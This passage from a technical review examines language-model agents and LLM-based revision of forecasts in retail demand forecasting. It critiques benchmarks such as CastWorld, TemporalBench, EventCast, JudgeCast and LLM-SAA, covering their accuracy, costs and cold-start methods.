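ARIMAX is the only classical baseline in the table, which omits boosted trees, seasonal naive and exponential smoothing. The table also omits a simple average of the four foundation models that the agent can call, so the closest comparison is with the best single model, Chronos. An average might not have done better here, because the other three models had errors 23% to 28% above that of Chronos. But averages often beat their components in retail tests, and if an agent begins by blending forecasts, its measured gain includes any gain from blending.

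The same team built the benchmark and the winning agent, and its members helped write several of the competing systems, including AlphaCast, CastFlow and CastFSR.

A second experiment suggests that the agent's own design explains little of its lead. The team put the toolkits of all six rival agents into the CastWorld environment, ran each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 250 tasks, and scored the forecasts out of 100. The basic score is

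$$F = \frac{100}{1 + (0.45\,\text{MASE} + 0.35\,\text{RMSSE})/0.80}$$

The seven toolkits scored between 61.9 and 63.1. Near that level, one point corresponds to about a 4% difference in error. MoiraiAgent's toolkit scored highest at 63.08, CastWorld's scored 63.05, and TimeSeriesScientist's scored 62.12. Six repeat runs with identical settings varied from 62.2 to 63.0, so most of the differences between toolkits could be due to chance.

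TimeSeriesScientist's error was 72% higher than the CastWorld agent's in the main table, but the gap nearly disappeared in the shared environment. The most likely reason is that this environment gives every agent the same context and the same four foundation models. A retailer choosing an agent should therefore spend more effort on the data and numerical models the agent can use than on how its steps are organised.

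### Searching again, and knowing when to stop

Agents are supposed to use a first forecast to find out what they still need to know, but the 15 language models tested on the 250 tasks seldom did this. They usually gathered information, wrote one forecast and submitted it. Twelve of the 15 sought new information after their first forecast in fewer than a quarter of tasks. The models averaged between 1.00 and 1.43 forecasts per task, even though most made more than ten tool calls.

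Revisions helped more often than they hurt, but one in four made the forecast worse. On 48 tasks, GPT-6 Astra revised its forecast in 19 and submitted a version worse than its first in 4 of those. DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised in 9 and submitted a worse version in 3. The agents could not tell when a revision was worse because the checks available to them cover a forecast's format, not its error.

More searching improved forecasts slightly. When the environment blocked new information after the first forecast, DeepSeek's forecast error (MASE) rose by 0.022 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.052), so the true effect may be zero. Cutting DeepSeek's budget from 30 rounds to 6 raised MASE by 0.039 (interval 0.009 to 0.071). Most of the benefit of a longer run came within the first 12 rounds.

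### Agents on fresh-grocery sales

Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TemporalBench*, tested agents on Dingdong's grocery data, the set with marked stockouts. The 44 retail tasks involve forecasting hourly sales. In the published example, the agent is given 480 hours of data and forecasts the next 112. They compared a single prompted model with TimeSeriesScientist and with three general-purpose frameworks, AgentScope, MetaGPT and CAMEL, which organise several language-model roles into a workflow. All five used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

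| System | Success, history-only | Average error | Success, with an event | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompted model | 98% | 0.12 | 80% | 0.34 |
| TimeSeriesScientist | 43% | 0.35 | 80% | 0.51 |
| AgentScope | 42% | 0.12 | 24% | 0.20 |
| MetaGPT | 91% | 0.13 | 89% | 0.24 |
| CAMEL | 93% | 0.13 | 93% | 0.28 |

Weng and colleagues don't formally define "success", but they don't use it to mean an accurate forecast. They also call it execution success, and the failures they list are answers in the wrong format, with the wrong number of values, or with extreme errors. AgentScope's error of 0.12 therefore seems to cover only the 42% of tasks where it returned a usable answer. If extreme errors count as failures, the average may exclude them too.

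On history-only tasks, no agent had a lower error than the single prompt, which also had the highest success rate. Forecasts of the wrong length made up more than 40% of AgentScope's failures and nearly two-thirds of MetaGPT's. Language models also returned the wrong number of values on the longer horizons of GIFT-Eval-CTX. A few lines of code that count the values would catch this.

All five systems had a higher average error when the prompt also described an event, such as a period of deep discounts. This is weak evidence that events confuse agents, because the two averages cover different sets of successful tasks. The grocery data also has no reliable record of events, so the team inserted artificial ones and simulated their effect on sales.

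The results with other language models should be read with caution. AgentScope and CAMEL have identical published figures in every cell with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and TimeSeriesScientist has identical figures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because of a copying error. The study has no numerical baseline, so it cannot show whether any of these systems would forecast better than repeating last week's sales.

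### Rewriting the prompt

Some agents revise their instructions instead of their forecast. Jalori, Verma and Arık (2025), in *FLAIRR-TS*, used three language-model and search roles in a loop:

1. A retrieval step finds the two past stretches most correlated with the recent history and adds them, with what followed, to the prompt.
2. A forecaster, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a forecast.
3. The program measures the error against recent true values.
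4. A refiner reads all earlier prompts and their errors and suggests changes, such as paying more attention to recent swings.

The loop runs up to five times, with three trial forecasts each time, and stops early when an attempt reduces the error by less than 5%. A shop could run it only on past weeks, and would then use the winning prompt for the coming week.

The FLAIRR-TS paper reports the lowest error in 14 of 20 comparisons. That count includes results from both FLAIRR-TS and prompts that the researchers wrote by hand after studying its output, one of which asks the model to forecast a game character's health points. With the same Gemini model, the hand-written prompts were more accurate than FLAIRR-TS in all 12 cases for which the paper gives figures, so FLAIRR-TS mainly saves the effort of writing prompts by hand.

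Two of the data sets, flu cases and Chicago temperatures, use test periods after Gemini's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the answers. But the baselines on them look broken. PatchTST's average error on temperatures over the next 24 hours was 1.55 standard deviations, against 0.110 for FLAIRR-TS. That is far too large an error for a working model at that range. The paper has no retail data and no classical baseline.

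### Agents that write forecasting programs

Another kind of agent writes a forecasting program, tests it on past data and uses the errors to improve it. The final program runs without a language model, so it avoids the problems of writing numbers digit by digit. An analyst can also inspect the code.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search, driven by Google's Gemini models, that generated more than a thousand candidate programs for GIFT-Eval and used validation data to choose among them. The first search reached a MASE of 0.82. The error fell after the search was given a hint to use a software library of public holidays, and a final run of 500 candidates brought it to 0.734 on held-out test data. That was a strong result for readable code, but Chronos-2 has since scored 0.698 on the same benchmark without any search.

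SEA-TS works similarly. Xu and colleagues describe it as a search over candidate algorithms that evolves their code based on their error on held-out data. *EvoCast* (2026), which presents an agent that redesigns forecasting models over several rounds, adds that SEA-TS reviews its code and uses feedback from earlier attempts.

Xu and colleagues warn that searches like these, which test many programs on one validation period, can select a program that merely suits that period. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally accurate and their validation errors vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of them will look about 6% better than average, and that advantage will vanish on new data. *TS-RSI* (2026) also cites a finding by Gideoni and co-authors that simple baselines are competitive with evolving code.

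The most useful test for a retailer is *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, Claude Code running Claude Fable 5, writes code around the forecasting model TimesFM 3.0, whose weights stay fixed. The code can add calendar inputs, change which past data the model receives, or correct its output. The agent revises its code on earlier windows of past data, and programs are then kept or dropped based on their performance on later windows. This reduces the risk of choosing a program that did well only by chance.

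For each new forecast, the system also chooses among the programs it has kept. It looks for past windows $s$ that resemble the present one, gives each a weight $w_s$ for its similarity, and picks the program $p$ with the lowest weighted error:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\frac{\sum_s w_s\,\ell(p,s)}{\sum_s w_s}$$

Here $\ell(p,s)$ is the error of program $p$ on window $s$ relative to plain TimesFM. Suppose a program scored 0.9 on a very similar window with weight 3, and 1.2 on a less similar one with weight 1. Its weighted average error is 0.975, so the system ranks it above plain TimesFM, which scores 1 by definition.

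On TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks, the agent cut TimesFM's normalised MASE by 1.5%, from 0.640 to 0.630. On one supply-chain demand task it cut MASE by 6.7%, from 0.558 to 0.520. The agent's code looked for holidays on which past demand had repeatedly been zero and set the forecast for those days to zero. The agent found this rule without being told it, but a planner who knew the business could add it by hand, and boosted trees with a holiday column would probably learn it.

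The agent beat plain TimesFM only when it could see its programs' errors and revise them. Without that feedback, the same number of programs gave a MASE of 0.650 on TIME, worse than plain TimesFM. On FEV-bench, a second benchmark of 100 tasks, plain TimesFM had a MASE skill score of 37.8%, and the agent scored 30.5% without feedback and 40.6% with it. When forecasting parking spaces, the agent first blended in a separate calendar model, saw the error rise, and switched to giving TimesFM the calendar as an input. The CastWorld agents had no such feedback when they decided whether to keep a revision.

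The gain also depends on the starting model. The same agent cut the error of Chronos-2 by about 2% and that of LPTM, a weaker foundation model, by about 4%.

### The cost of 30,000 forecasts

A large retailer with 30,000 item-and-store series would need 30,000 agent runs for each round of forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of eight agent papers, none of which reported running costs. Pan and colleagues do publish token counts and times, which the table multiplies by 30,000. Prices differ between models and providers, so the last column assumes an average of $1 per million tokens across input and output.

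| Model | Tokens per forecast | Time per forecast | Tokens for 30,000 | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89,000 | 1,104 s | 2.7 billion | $2,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 200,000 | 195 s | 6.0 billion | $6,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 401,000 | 346 s | 12.0 billion | $12,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 512,000 | 104 s | 15.4 billion | $15,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 670,000 | 1,149 s | 20.1 billion | $20,100 |
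| Qwen3.8-flash | 868,000 | 777 s | 26.0 billion | $26,000 |

A model with a low price per token can still produce expensive forecasts, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Time is a smaller obstacle than cost. GPT-6 Astra would need 120 days to make the forecasts one after another, but only eight hours with 360 runs at once.

The cost per unit sold looks highest for slow sellers. At $1 per million tokens, one GPT-6 Astra forecast costs about 40 cents. An item that sells 0.3 units a day sells about eight units in four weeks, so a four-week forecast adds about 5 cents per unit. Updating the forecast every week raises that to 19 cents. Few groceries earn enough per unit for a modest gain in accuracy to cover that cost.

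A chain with ten stores and seven departments in each has only 70 department totals, and forecasting them all with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $28 at the same price. Department totals are also closer to what CastWorld tested, since its Walmart series is the food sales of a whole store, not the sales of a single item.

Agents that write forecasting programs avoid most of the expense. The retailer pays for the search once per forecasting task, and the finished code then costs the same to run on all 30,000 series as the numerical model. The retailer has to repeat the search when the business changes enough to make the old rules wrong, for example when a chain starts opening on a holiday when it used to close.

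## What happens when a language model revises a business's statistical forecast?

At many companies, a planner adjusts the statistical forecast before anyone places an order. The software might forecast 100 cases of juice for next week, and a planner who knows about a promotion might change that to 150. Researchers have begun to give this task to language models. A revision is worth making only if it is closer to actual sales than the original forecast, so a useful study measures the accuracy of both.

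### What planners get right and wrong

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Planners' changes improved average accuracy at three of the four. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering one. Upward changes were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

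Some simple arithmetic shows when a change helps. Let $r$ be the correction a forecast needs, meaning actual sales minus the forecast, and let $a$ be the planner's adjustment. The absolute error falls only if

$$|r-a| < |r|$$

A language model's revision makes a statistical forecast more accurate only if it moves the forecast toward actual sales, and by less than twice the original error. If the forecast is 100 and sales reach 130, any increase of less than 60 reduces the error and any decrease adds to it. If sales reach 103, an increase of 10 raises the error from 3 to 7.

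Small changes probably do badly because planners often make them without a specific reason. They are more likely to be a response to random variation in a forecast that was already about right, while large changes usually reflect real information, such as a promotion.

### Students against five language models

In August 2023, *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru) compared people with language models at revising statistical forecasts. The participants were 123 graduate business students with an average of a year and a half of business experience. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2.

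The students and the models forecast the next period's sales of the same 24 products from an Australian maker of breakfast and health foods. They had data from 24 past periods and a statistical forecast. They also knew whether a promotion was planned and whether competitors' activity would push sales up or down, by at most 10%. The students saw the data as a chart, and the models received it as a table.

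After adjustment for sales volume, GPT-4's average percentage error was 0.7 percentage points higher than the students', Bing's was 2.7 points higher and Bard's was 4.9 points higher, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. Llama 2's error was 9.2 points higher and GPT-3.5's was 14.8 points higher, and both gaps were significant. Each model made at most 24 forecasts, so the estimates are rough. For GPT-4, the 95% interval runs from about 4 points better than the students to about 6 points worse.

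Promotions significantly raised forecast error for the students (by 3.3 points), Llama 2 (by about 21) and GPT-3.5 (by about 30), but not for GPT-4, Bing or Bard. GPT-4's error rose by about as much as the students', but it made so few forecasts that the rise could be due to chance. For some promoted products, the statistical forecast already included the promotion's effect, but this made no significant difference to the error of the students or any single model.

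The main tests compare the forecasters with each other, not with the statistical forecast they started from, so they cannot show whether anyone's revision improved it. The five models are also long out of date, and students are not professional planners, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest.

### Event notes at ByteDance

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EventCast*, give the language model a smaller job. Their system has run on a major e-commerce platform since March 2025, and most of the team work for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The language model reads about coming events and writes short notes, but it never writes a sales figure. The system works in five steps:

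1. It collects records that business teams already keep, including calendars of campaigns and holidays, incentive rules and free-text campaign reports. The reports contain typos and shorthand such as "5off20", meaning five dollars off an order over twenty dollars.
2. For each country and date, it asks the language model a fixed list of questions. Is the date in a holiday, and is the holiday national or regional? Will people shop or travel? Which campaign is running, and what is the minimum order for the shipping offer?
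3. It keeps only a short summary. One published example records the first day of a state-level holiday, a campaign of level 12, a shipping threshold of one dollar and an expected surge in demand.
4. A small trained network turns the words of the summary into a vector and adds it to another vector that represents the last 14 days of data.
5. The network produces two forecasts, one for the underlying trend and one that takes events into account, and blends them.

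The blend is

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_{\text{trend}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\text{event}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.4. If the trend forecast is 100 and the event forecast is 200, the final forecast is 160. The system forecasts one to four days ahead, because the platform settles the details of its promotions only shortly before they start. ByteDance retrains the network every week on the latest 13 months of data.

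The test covers 160 regions in four countries. Hu and colleagues say in their summary that it lasted ten months, but the data they describe cover only January to August 2025. They also describe their main result, a 57.0% cut in MAE during event periods, as a maximum in one place and an average in another.

The 57.0% figure is a maximum, and the detailed results show that it comes from a single country. The next table compares EventCast with its strongest competitor, ChronosX, a version of Chronos that accepts extra inputs, using the published MAE averaged over the four horizons. The errors have no unit because the sales figures are normalised.

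| Country | ChronosX, event days | EventCast, event days | Cut | ChronosX, all days | EventCast, all days | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.383 | 0.319 | 17% | 0.516 | 0.302 | 42% |
| 02 | 1.312 | 0.564 | 57% | 0.896 | 0.795 | 11% |
| 03 | 2.086 | 1.147 | 45% | 1.684 | 1.652 | 2% |
| 04 | 0.710 | 0.446 | 37% | 0.788 | 0.694 | 12% |
| Average | 1.122 | 0.619 | 45% | 0.971 | 0.861 | 11% |

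The average cut is 45% on event days and 11% over all days. Hu and colleagues report 6.65% for all days because the averages at the bottom of their table do not match its rows.

EventCast may be less accurate than ChronosX on ordinary days in some countries. In country 03, its lead over ChronosX was 0.939 on event days but only 0.032 over all days. If events made up more than about 3% of the test, EventCast must have done worse on the remaining days. Events seem likely to have exceeded that share, since Hu and colleagues put promotions at 30% of "the total" and holidays at 15%, though they do not define the total. A company could avoid this problem by using EventCast only on days with a known event.

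### What the notes add

ChronosX and the other competing models received the same notes, so the 45% gap shows how well each network used them, not the value of the language model. Hu and colleagues measured the value of the notes by running several models with and without them. The notes cut ChronosX's error on event days from 1.122 to 0.855 one day ahead, and from 3.854 to 1.324 four days ahead. The gain grows with the horizon because recent sales already reflect an event that has started, but not one that begins in three days.

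The notes did not help every model. PatchTST, which had to take them as extra input channels, had an average event-day error of 2.698 without them and 6.875 with them. EventCast's design therefore matters, and keeping a separate forecast for events seems to be part of it. In country 03, the event forecast alone had an error of 1.446, the trend forecast alone 4.015 and the blend 1.147. (Hu and colleagues label the first two the other way round in their discussion, which contradicts their formula. The formula is more plausible, since the 4.015 comes from errors that grow steeply with the horizon, as they do for forecasts that ignore events.)

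The study does not compare the language model with a model that uses a plain event calendar. ByteDance's database already lists campaign levels, holiday dates and incentive periods in tables. Boosted trees that take these as input columns would be the natural comparison, since LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, did well on heavily promoted product lines in Iyer and Dabbeeru's retail tests. The language model should be most useful for free-text reports and new combinations of events, but Hu and colleagues did not test those separately.

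### One air route at Chinese New Year

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, tested a system built at the travel company Trip.com. A language model agent revises a TimesFM forecast in a table with four columns: the date, actual sales, the original forecast and an editable copy. It can change only the copy, either by multiplying, adding to or capping the values over a range of dates, or by replacing the values for single days. It must attach evidence and a confidence level to every change. Because the original forecast stays in the table, the company can later check whether each change helped.

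The test data are daily ticket sales on one popular Chinese air route from January 2024 to May 2026. Liao and colleagues rescaled the figures to hide the real volumes, so the errors are not measured in tickets. In the main case, the agent forecast 23 days from 1 February 2026, including the nine-day Spring Festival holiday. During the holiday, its mean absolute error (MAE) was 102. Prophet, a widely used statistical forecasting program, had an MAE of 507 even with holiday information, and TimesFM alone had an MAE of 857.

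Spring Festival follows the lunar calendar, so a forecast that copies last year's sales date by date puts the holiday on the wrong days. In the data, the holiday began on 28 January in 2025 and on 15 February in 2026. According to its log, the agent looked up the matching days of the 2025 holiday, found sales about 63% below TimesFM's forecast for 2026, and entered the 2025 values day by day as its new forecast.

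A seasonal naive forecast aligned to the lunar calendar would copy the same days, so it would have produced almost the same nine numbers and probably an MAE close to 102. Liao and colleagues did not run one. Their result shows that the agent can find a sensible rule without a programmer, but it improved on Prophet by 80% mostly because Prophet handled this holiday badly.

A second run forecast 126 days, starting at the end of December 2025. The table gives the MAE for each holiday. The row for other days is calculated from the published averages.

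| Days scored | Prophet | TimesFM | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year, 3 days | 241 | 304 | 28 |
| Spring Festival, 9 days | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival, 3 days | 199 | 324 | 169 |
| Labour Day, 5 days | 188 | 516 | 59 |
| Other 106 days | 153 | 204 | 205 |
| All 126 days | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The agent had the lowest error on all four holidays but was slightly worse than Prophet over the whole period. On ordinary days it kept TimesFM's forecast, which was about a third less accurate than Prophet's, and its holiday revisions did not make up for the weaker forecast on those 106 days. Labour Day also falls on fixed dates, and the agent again copied the previous year's values, so a simple rule that reuses last year's values for the same dates would have matched it there.

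Liao and colleagues also tested whether the agent could learn from its past errors. After each of three ordinary weeks, the system wrote a note on how far off the forecast had been. Access to these notes raised the MAE from 172 to 176 in the second week and cut it from 93 to 60 in the third. Two weeks on one route are too few to show a reliable benefit.

### Finding the forecasts that need changing

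Changing every forecast would be slow, and small changes may make forecasts worse. A model that could pick out the bad forecasts would save planners much of the work. In *The Forecast Critic*, a study from Amazon, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed five 2025 language models a chart of past values and a forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable.

The first test used 500 artificial series at a time. The team spoiled half of the forecasts by moving them up or down, changing the trend, stretching or compressing the cycle, or adding false spikes. They scored the model's answers with F1, which combines the share of flagged forecasts that were bad with the share of bad forecasts that the model flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect score.

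On a mixture of all the errors, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.88, compared with 0.97 for one human expert. The models were good at spotting a wrong trend but poor at spotting a stretched or compressed cycle. Newer and larger Claude models did not do better.

The team then added the dates of past and coming promotions to the prompt, and the best F1 score was 0.84. The hardest case for every model was a forecast that showed no rise for a coming promotion even though earlier promotions had raised sales. Missing this mistake is costly for a retailer, because the shop would run out of the product it is advertising.

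One test used 1,000 real forecasts that Chronos had made for Walmart products in the M5 data. At first the models called most of the forecasts unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. Even with that same instruction, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 2% of the forecasts and Claude Opus 4 flagged nearly 40%. A planning team using Claude Opus 4 would therefore have nearly twenty times as many flagged forecasts to review.

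Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged about 9% of the forecasts, and their median error, measured by CRPS relative to sales, was 30% higher than that of the rest. This does not show that a planner could have improved them. Some products sell so erratically that every forecast of them is poor, and in one published example, the model flagged a forecast because it failed to reflect the volatility of past sales. A simple rule that flagged the most erratic products might have picked out many of the same items. Bhan and colleagues did not test such a rule or revise the flagged forecasts to see whether accuracy improved.

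### A system that learns from its revisions

The system in *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) follows a planner's routine more closely. Chronos-2 first makes a forecast from past values alone. GPT-5 mini then labels the expected effect of each driver, such as a promotion or the weather, on each future period with one of five marks, from strongly down to strongly up. In a second step, it converts the marks into an amount to add to or subtract from the forecast.

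The system also learns from experience without retraining either model. Suppose a shop sells more than forecast during a rainy promotion. The promotion may have been stronger than expected, or the rain may have kept fewer people away, and the size of the error doesn't show which. Once actual sales are known, GPT-5 mini receives the error and proposes four alternative sets of marks. The system converts each set, and the original one, into an adjustment. It stores the best of the five if that adjustment would have been more accurate than the unrevised forecast, and retrieves the most similar stored cases when it makes later forecasts. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the stored explanation may still misidentify the cause.

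The table gives the MAE on the three data sets from retail. Rossmann is a drugstore chain and Rohlik is an online grocer.

| Data | Days ahead | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2 with drivers | JudgeCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann, sales of 10 stores | 48 | 1,311 | Not reported | 1,197 |
| Rohlik, orders at 7 warehouses | 61 | 546 | 586 | 524 |
| M5, item sales | 28 | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.01 |

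The revisions cut the error by 9% on Rossmann, 4% on Rohlik and under 1% on M5. The small gain on M5 fits the earlier finding that prices and promotions do little to predict sales at Walmart. The Rossmann comparison favours JudgeCast, because the method it was compared with had no information about promotions.

Kwon and colleagues chose the Rohlik and M5 tasks because giving the drivers directly to Chronos-2 had not helped there. Where it does help, it can help far more than a revision. On German electricity prices, the squared error was 224 with past values only, 159 with JudgeCast and 73 when Chronos-2 received the drivers itself. When the team shifted one driver by 12 hours to imitate bad data, JudgeCast had the lower error, at 186 compared with 196 for Chronos-2 with drivers. A retailer with an accurate promotion calendar should probably give it to the numerical model first. Revision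 by a language model looks more useful when the calendar is unreliable.

On the Rossmann data, the procedure depended on the stored cases; without them, its MAE was 1,386, worse than leaving the forecast alone. Asking for an adjustment directly, without the five marks, gave an MAE of 1,249. The worst of the reported versions, with an MAE of 1,632, stored the model's original decisions whenever they had happened to improve a forecast. A revision can improve a forecast even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, and a system that copies the revision will repeat that reasoning.

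### Three ways a revision fails

Kwon and colleagues also examined cases in which JudgeCast made the forecast worse. They come from PJM, an American electricity market, and the team does not report how common each type was. All three can happen in a shop:

- The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Similar past periods suggested that the price would be lower than the forecast, for example, and it turned out higher.
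- The forecast was already accurate, and the adjustment moved it away from the outcome.
- The correction needed to change direction partway through the forecast, but the adjustment stayed on one side. A grocer would see this if shoppers stocked up before a holiday and stayed at home during it, so that the forecast was first too low and then too high.

The inequality for planners' adjustments covers all of these cases. The change had the wrong sign, was more than twice the correction needed, or kept its sign when the needed correction reversed. In the first two cases, similar past periods generally supported the change, so more careful reasoning from the same information would probably have led to the same mistake. The CastWorld agents similarly could not tell when their revision was worse than their first forecast.

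A retailer can limit the damage from bad revisions by applying only part of each change the model proposes. Applying half of a change halves the harm when the change is in the wrong direction, but gives up half the gain when the change is the right size. The retailer can use past revisions to find which share works best if it has kept the original forecasts.

### Forecast error and business results

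Companies that deploy these systems often report results other than forecast error. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents tried with a large supermarket chain. One agent drafts purchase orders and another plans deliveries from the warehouse to the stores. Supply-chain managers rated the orders 4.7 out of 5, and the delivery routes were 16% shorter than in the manual plans.

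These results do not measure forecasting, because the ordering agent receives the demand forecast as an input. Its evaluation includes no forecast error, stock-out rate or waste figures. Bandara and colleagues still say the system matches supply to demand better. They also cite a prototype by Ren and co-authors that reduced stock-outs and inventory costs in a smaller retail setting.

Even a measured fall in stock-outs is weak evidence of a better forecast, because a shop can reduce stock-outs by ordering more. Suppose a shop forecasts that daily demand for an item is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units. If it orders 100, it runs short one day in three and has about 7 units left over on average. With the same forecast, it could order 120 and never run short, but it would have 20 units left over on average. A claim about stock-outs therefore also needs a figure for leftover stock or waste.

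Hu and colleagues measured forecast error at ByteDance and report that warehouse managers use the forecasts every morning to plan staffing. They give no figures for staffing costs, late orders or stock-outs, and no comparison with regions that kept the old system. The Trip.com results come from past data on a single route, so they also cannot show how the revisions would affect a company's decisions.

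A randomised trial could measure both forecast error and business results. A retailer would record the original and the revised forecast for every item and store, then choose at random which of the two determines each order. It could compare the errors of the two forecasts on all items, and compare stockouts, waste and profit between the two groups. It would also need to mark every stockout, because sales understate demand when an item sells out, which can make the lower forecast look more accurate than it was.

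## Can a language model forecast demand for a product with no sales history?

Exponential smoothing and seasonal naive need past sales, so they cannot give a planner a starting forecast to revise for a new product. MASE cannot be calculated either, because it divides by errors on past sales. Forecasters have to use the sales of similar products, the new product's attributes, or surveys of what people would buy.

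A company also needs such a forecast to decide both which products to launch and how many of each to make. Suppose three new jackets will sell 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units. A forecast of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 ranks them correctly but is useless for deciding how many to make.

### Borrowing from similar products

The traditional method is to find past launches that resemble the new product and use their early sales. The Bass model, from 1969, adds a standard shape for the sales curve. If $m$ people will eventually buy the product and $N_{t-1}$ have bought it so far, sales in period $t$ are

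$$s_t = \left(p + q\,\frac{N_{t-1}}{m}\right)(m - N_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a remaining customer buys unprompted, and $q$ measures the influence of earlier buyers. With $m$ = 10,000, $p$ = 0.03 and $q$ = 0.4, the product sells 300 units in the first period. Once 2,000 people have bought it, it sells 880 units in the following period. Before launch, all three values have to come from comparable products.

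Machine-learning models learn how attributes relate to sales from many past products at once. *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (Avogaro, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2025) describes how early models used category, colour, fabric and discounts, and later ones added product photographs and Google search trends because a table misses much of what makes a garment sell.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *RAID*, compared eleven methods on nine data sets, including M5 and Favorita, after hiding the test items' entire sales history. This is a harder test than Iyer and Dabbeeru's, in which the withheld items still had recent sales. Foundation models did badly. Chronos's average rank worsened from 3.8 with past sales to 7.8 without them, because it cannot read product descriptions.

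RAID had the best average rank, 1.3. It uses a language model only to turn each description into a list of numbers, which it compares to find similar products. It takes the shape of the sales curve from those products and estimates the sales level separately. This matters because products with similar descriptions can have very different sales. Two versions of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker had nearly identical descriptions, but one sold 112 times as much per week as the other. LightGBM, trained on product attributes, came second with an average rank of 2.2 and was the most accurate method on M5.

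*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate many possible sales curves for each product. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible curve remains, guided by the product's attributes, the curves of similar past products and any early sales. On 86 Intel processors, its average error one to eight weeks ahead was 14.52, against 17.16 for the best competitor (a blend of curves from similar products) and 30.82 for the Bass model. These scores come from a rolling test, so they do not isolate forecasts made before launch.

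Their other test predicted how many "likes" language models would receive each day on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Removing the curves of similar products raised the error by 13%, and removing the attributes raised it by 5%. Neither test used data from retail, where products are cheaper, more numerous and often short-lived.

### Asking for a mean and a spread

The most direct way to use a language model is to give it a product description and ask how much the product will sell. Arunkumar and colleagues tried this with eight models from 2024 and 2025, without giving them any sales figures. On Amazon electronics, GPT-4o forecast 119 times the actual weekly volume, and four other models forecast 67 to 174 times the actual volume. Amazon does not publish unit sales for individual products, so the "volume" may be a smaller quantity, such as the number of reviews, which would explain part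 of the gap.

Adding the weekly sales of the five most similar products to the prompt removed most of the overestimation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's typical forecast fell from 173 times actual volume to 0.46 times, and the model then repeated the same average for all four weeks.

Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, gave the language model more to work with and judged it by the decisions that followed. SAA stands for sample average approximation, which means choosing the action that does best on average over a set of possible outcomes. In their retail test the steps were:

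1. Take one pair of trousers sold by the fashion chain H&M, and give the model its name, colour, department and description.
2. Add 100 reference items, each with its description and the mean and standard deviation of its weekly sales.
3. Ask the model for the mean and standard deviation of the target's weekly sales, and treat demand as a bell curve with those values.
4. Choose the order that would cost least if that curve were correct.
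5. Calculate what the order would have cost on the item's actual sales over 30 weeks in 2019.

The cost of an order is the pinball loss, with $q$ as the cost of being one unit short and $1-q$ as the cost of one unit left over. The score is the lowest possible cost divided by the cost of the chosen order:

$$C_q = \frac{\text{cost of the best order}}{\text{cost of the chosen order}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the order cost twice as much as necessary. Baek and colleagues repeated this for 300 items and four language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The baseline pooled the weekly sales of all 300 items and used the same distribution for every item.

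Averaged over different values of $q$, the language models did no better than this baseline, but they did much better at the worst value of $q$ for each item. This is probably because the pooled sales include the bestsellers. If running out is very expensive, the baseline orders almost as much of every item as of the most popular one, while the language model can at least predict that a niche item sells less.

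The average result is disappointing because the baseline ignores all differences between pairs of trousers. The test also omits two obvious alternatives that could use the same 100 reference items: averaging the sales of the most similar items, and training boosted trees on the items' attributes. It is easier than a real launch because Baek and colleagues dropped items with a week of zero sales, which excludes most slow sellers and failures. They also treated the 30 weeks as interchangeable, so the model did not have to predict a launch peak or a decline.

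### What a few real answers are worth

The H&M test does not show how many weeks of real sales would make the language model unnecessary. Baek and colleagues measured the value of extra data only in two tests based on individual customers. One used 600 Japanese people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to choose a menu. The other used bids for cocoa products in the Philippines to set a price. The table gives each method's result as a share of the best possible result. For cocoa, this share is an average over a range of production costs in pesos, and the basic product sells for 44 pesos.

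| Source of the estimate | Sushi menu, worst case | Cocoa price, costs of 0–32 | Cocoa price, costs of 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, describing the distribution | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, playing individual customers | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 5 real answers | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 15 real answers (sushi) or 10 (cocoa) | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 30 real answers (sushi) or 20 (cocoa) | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

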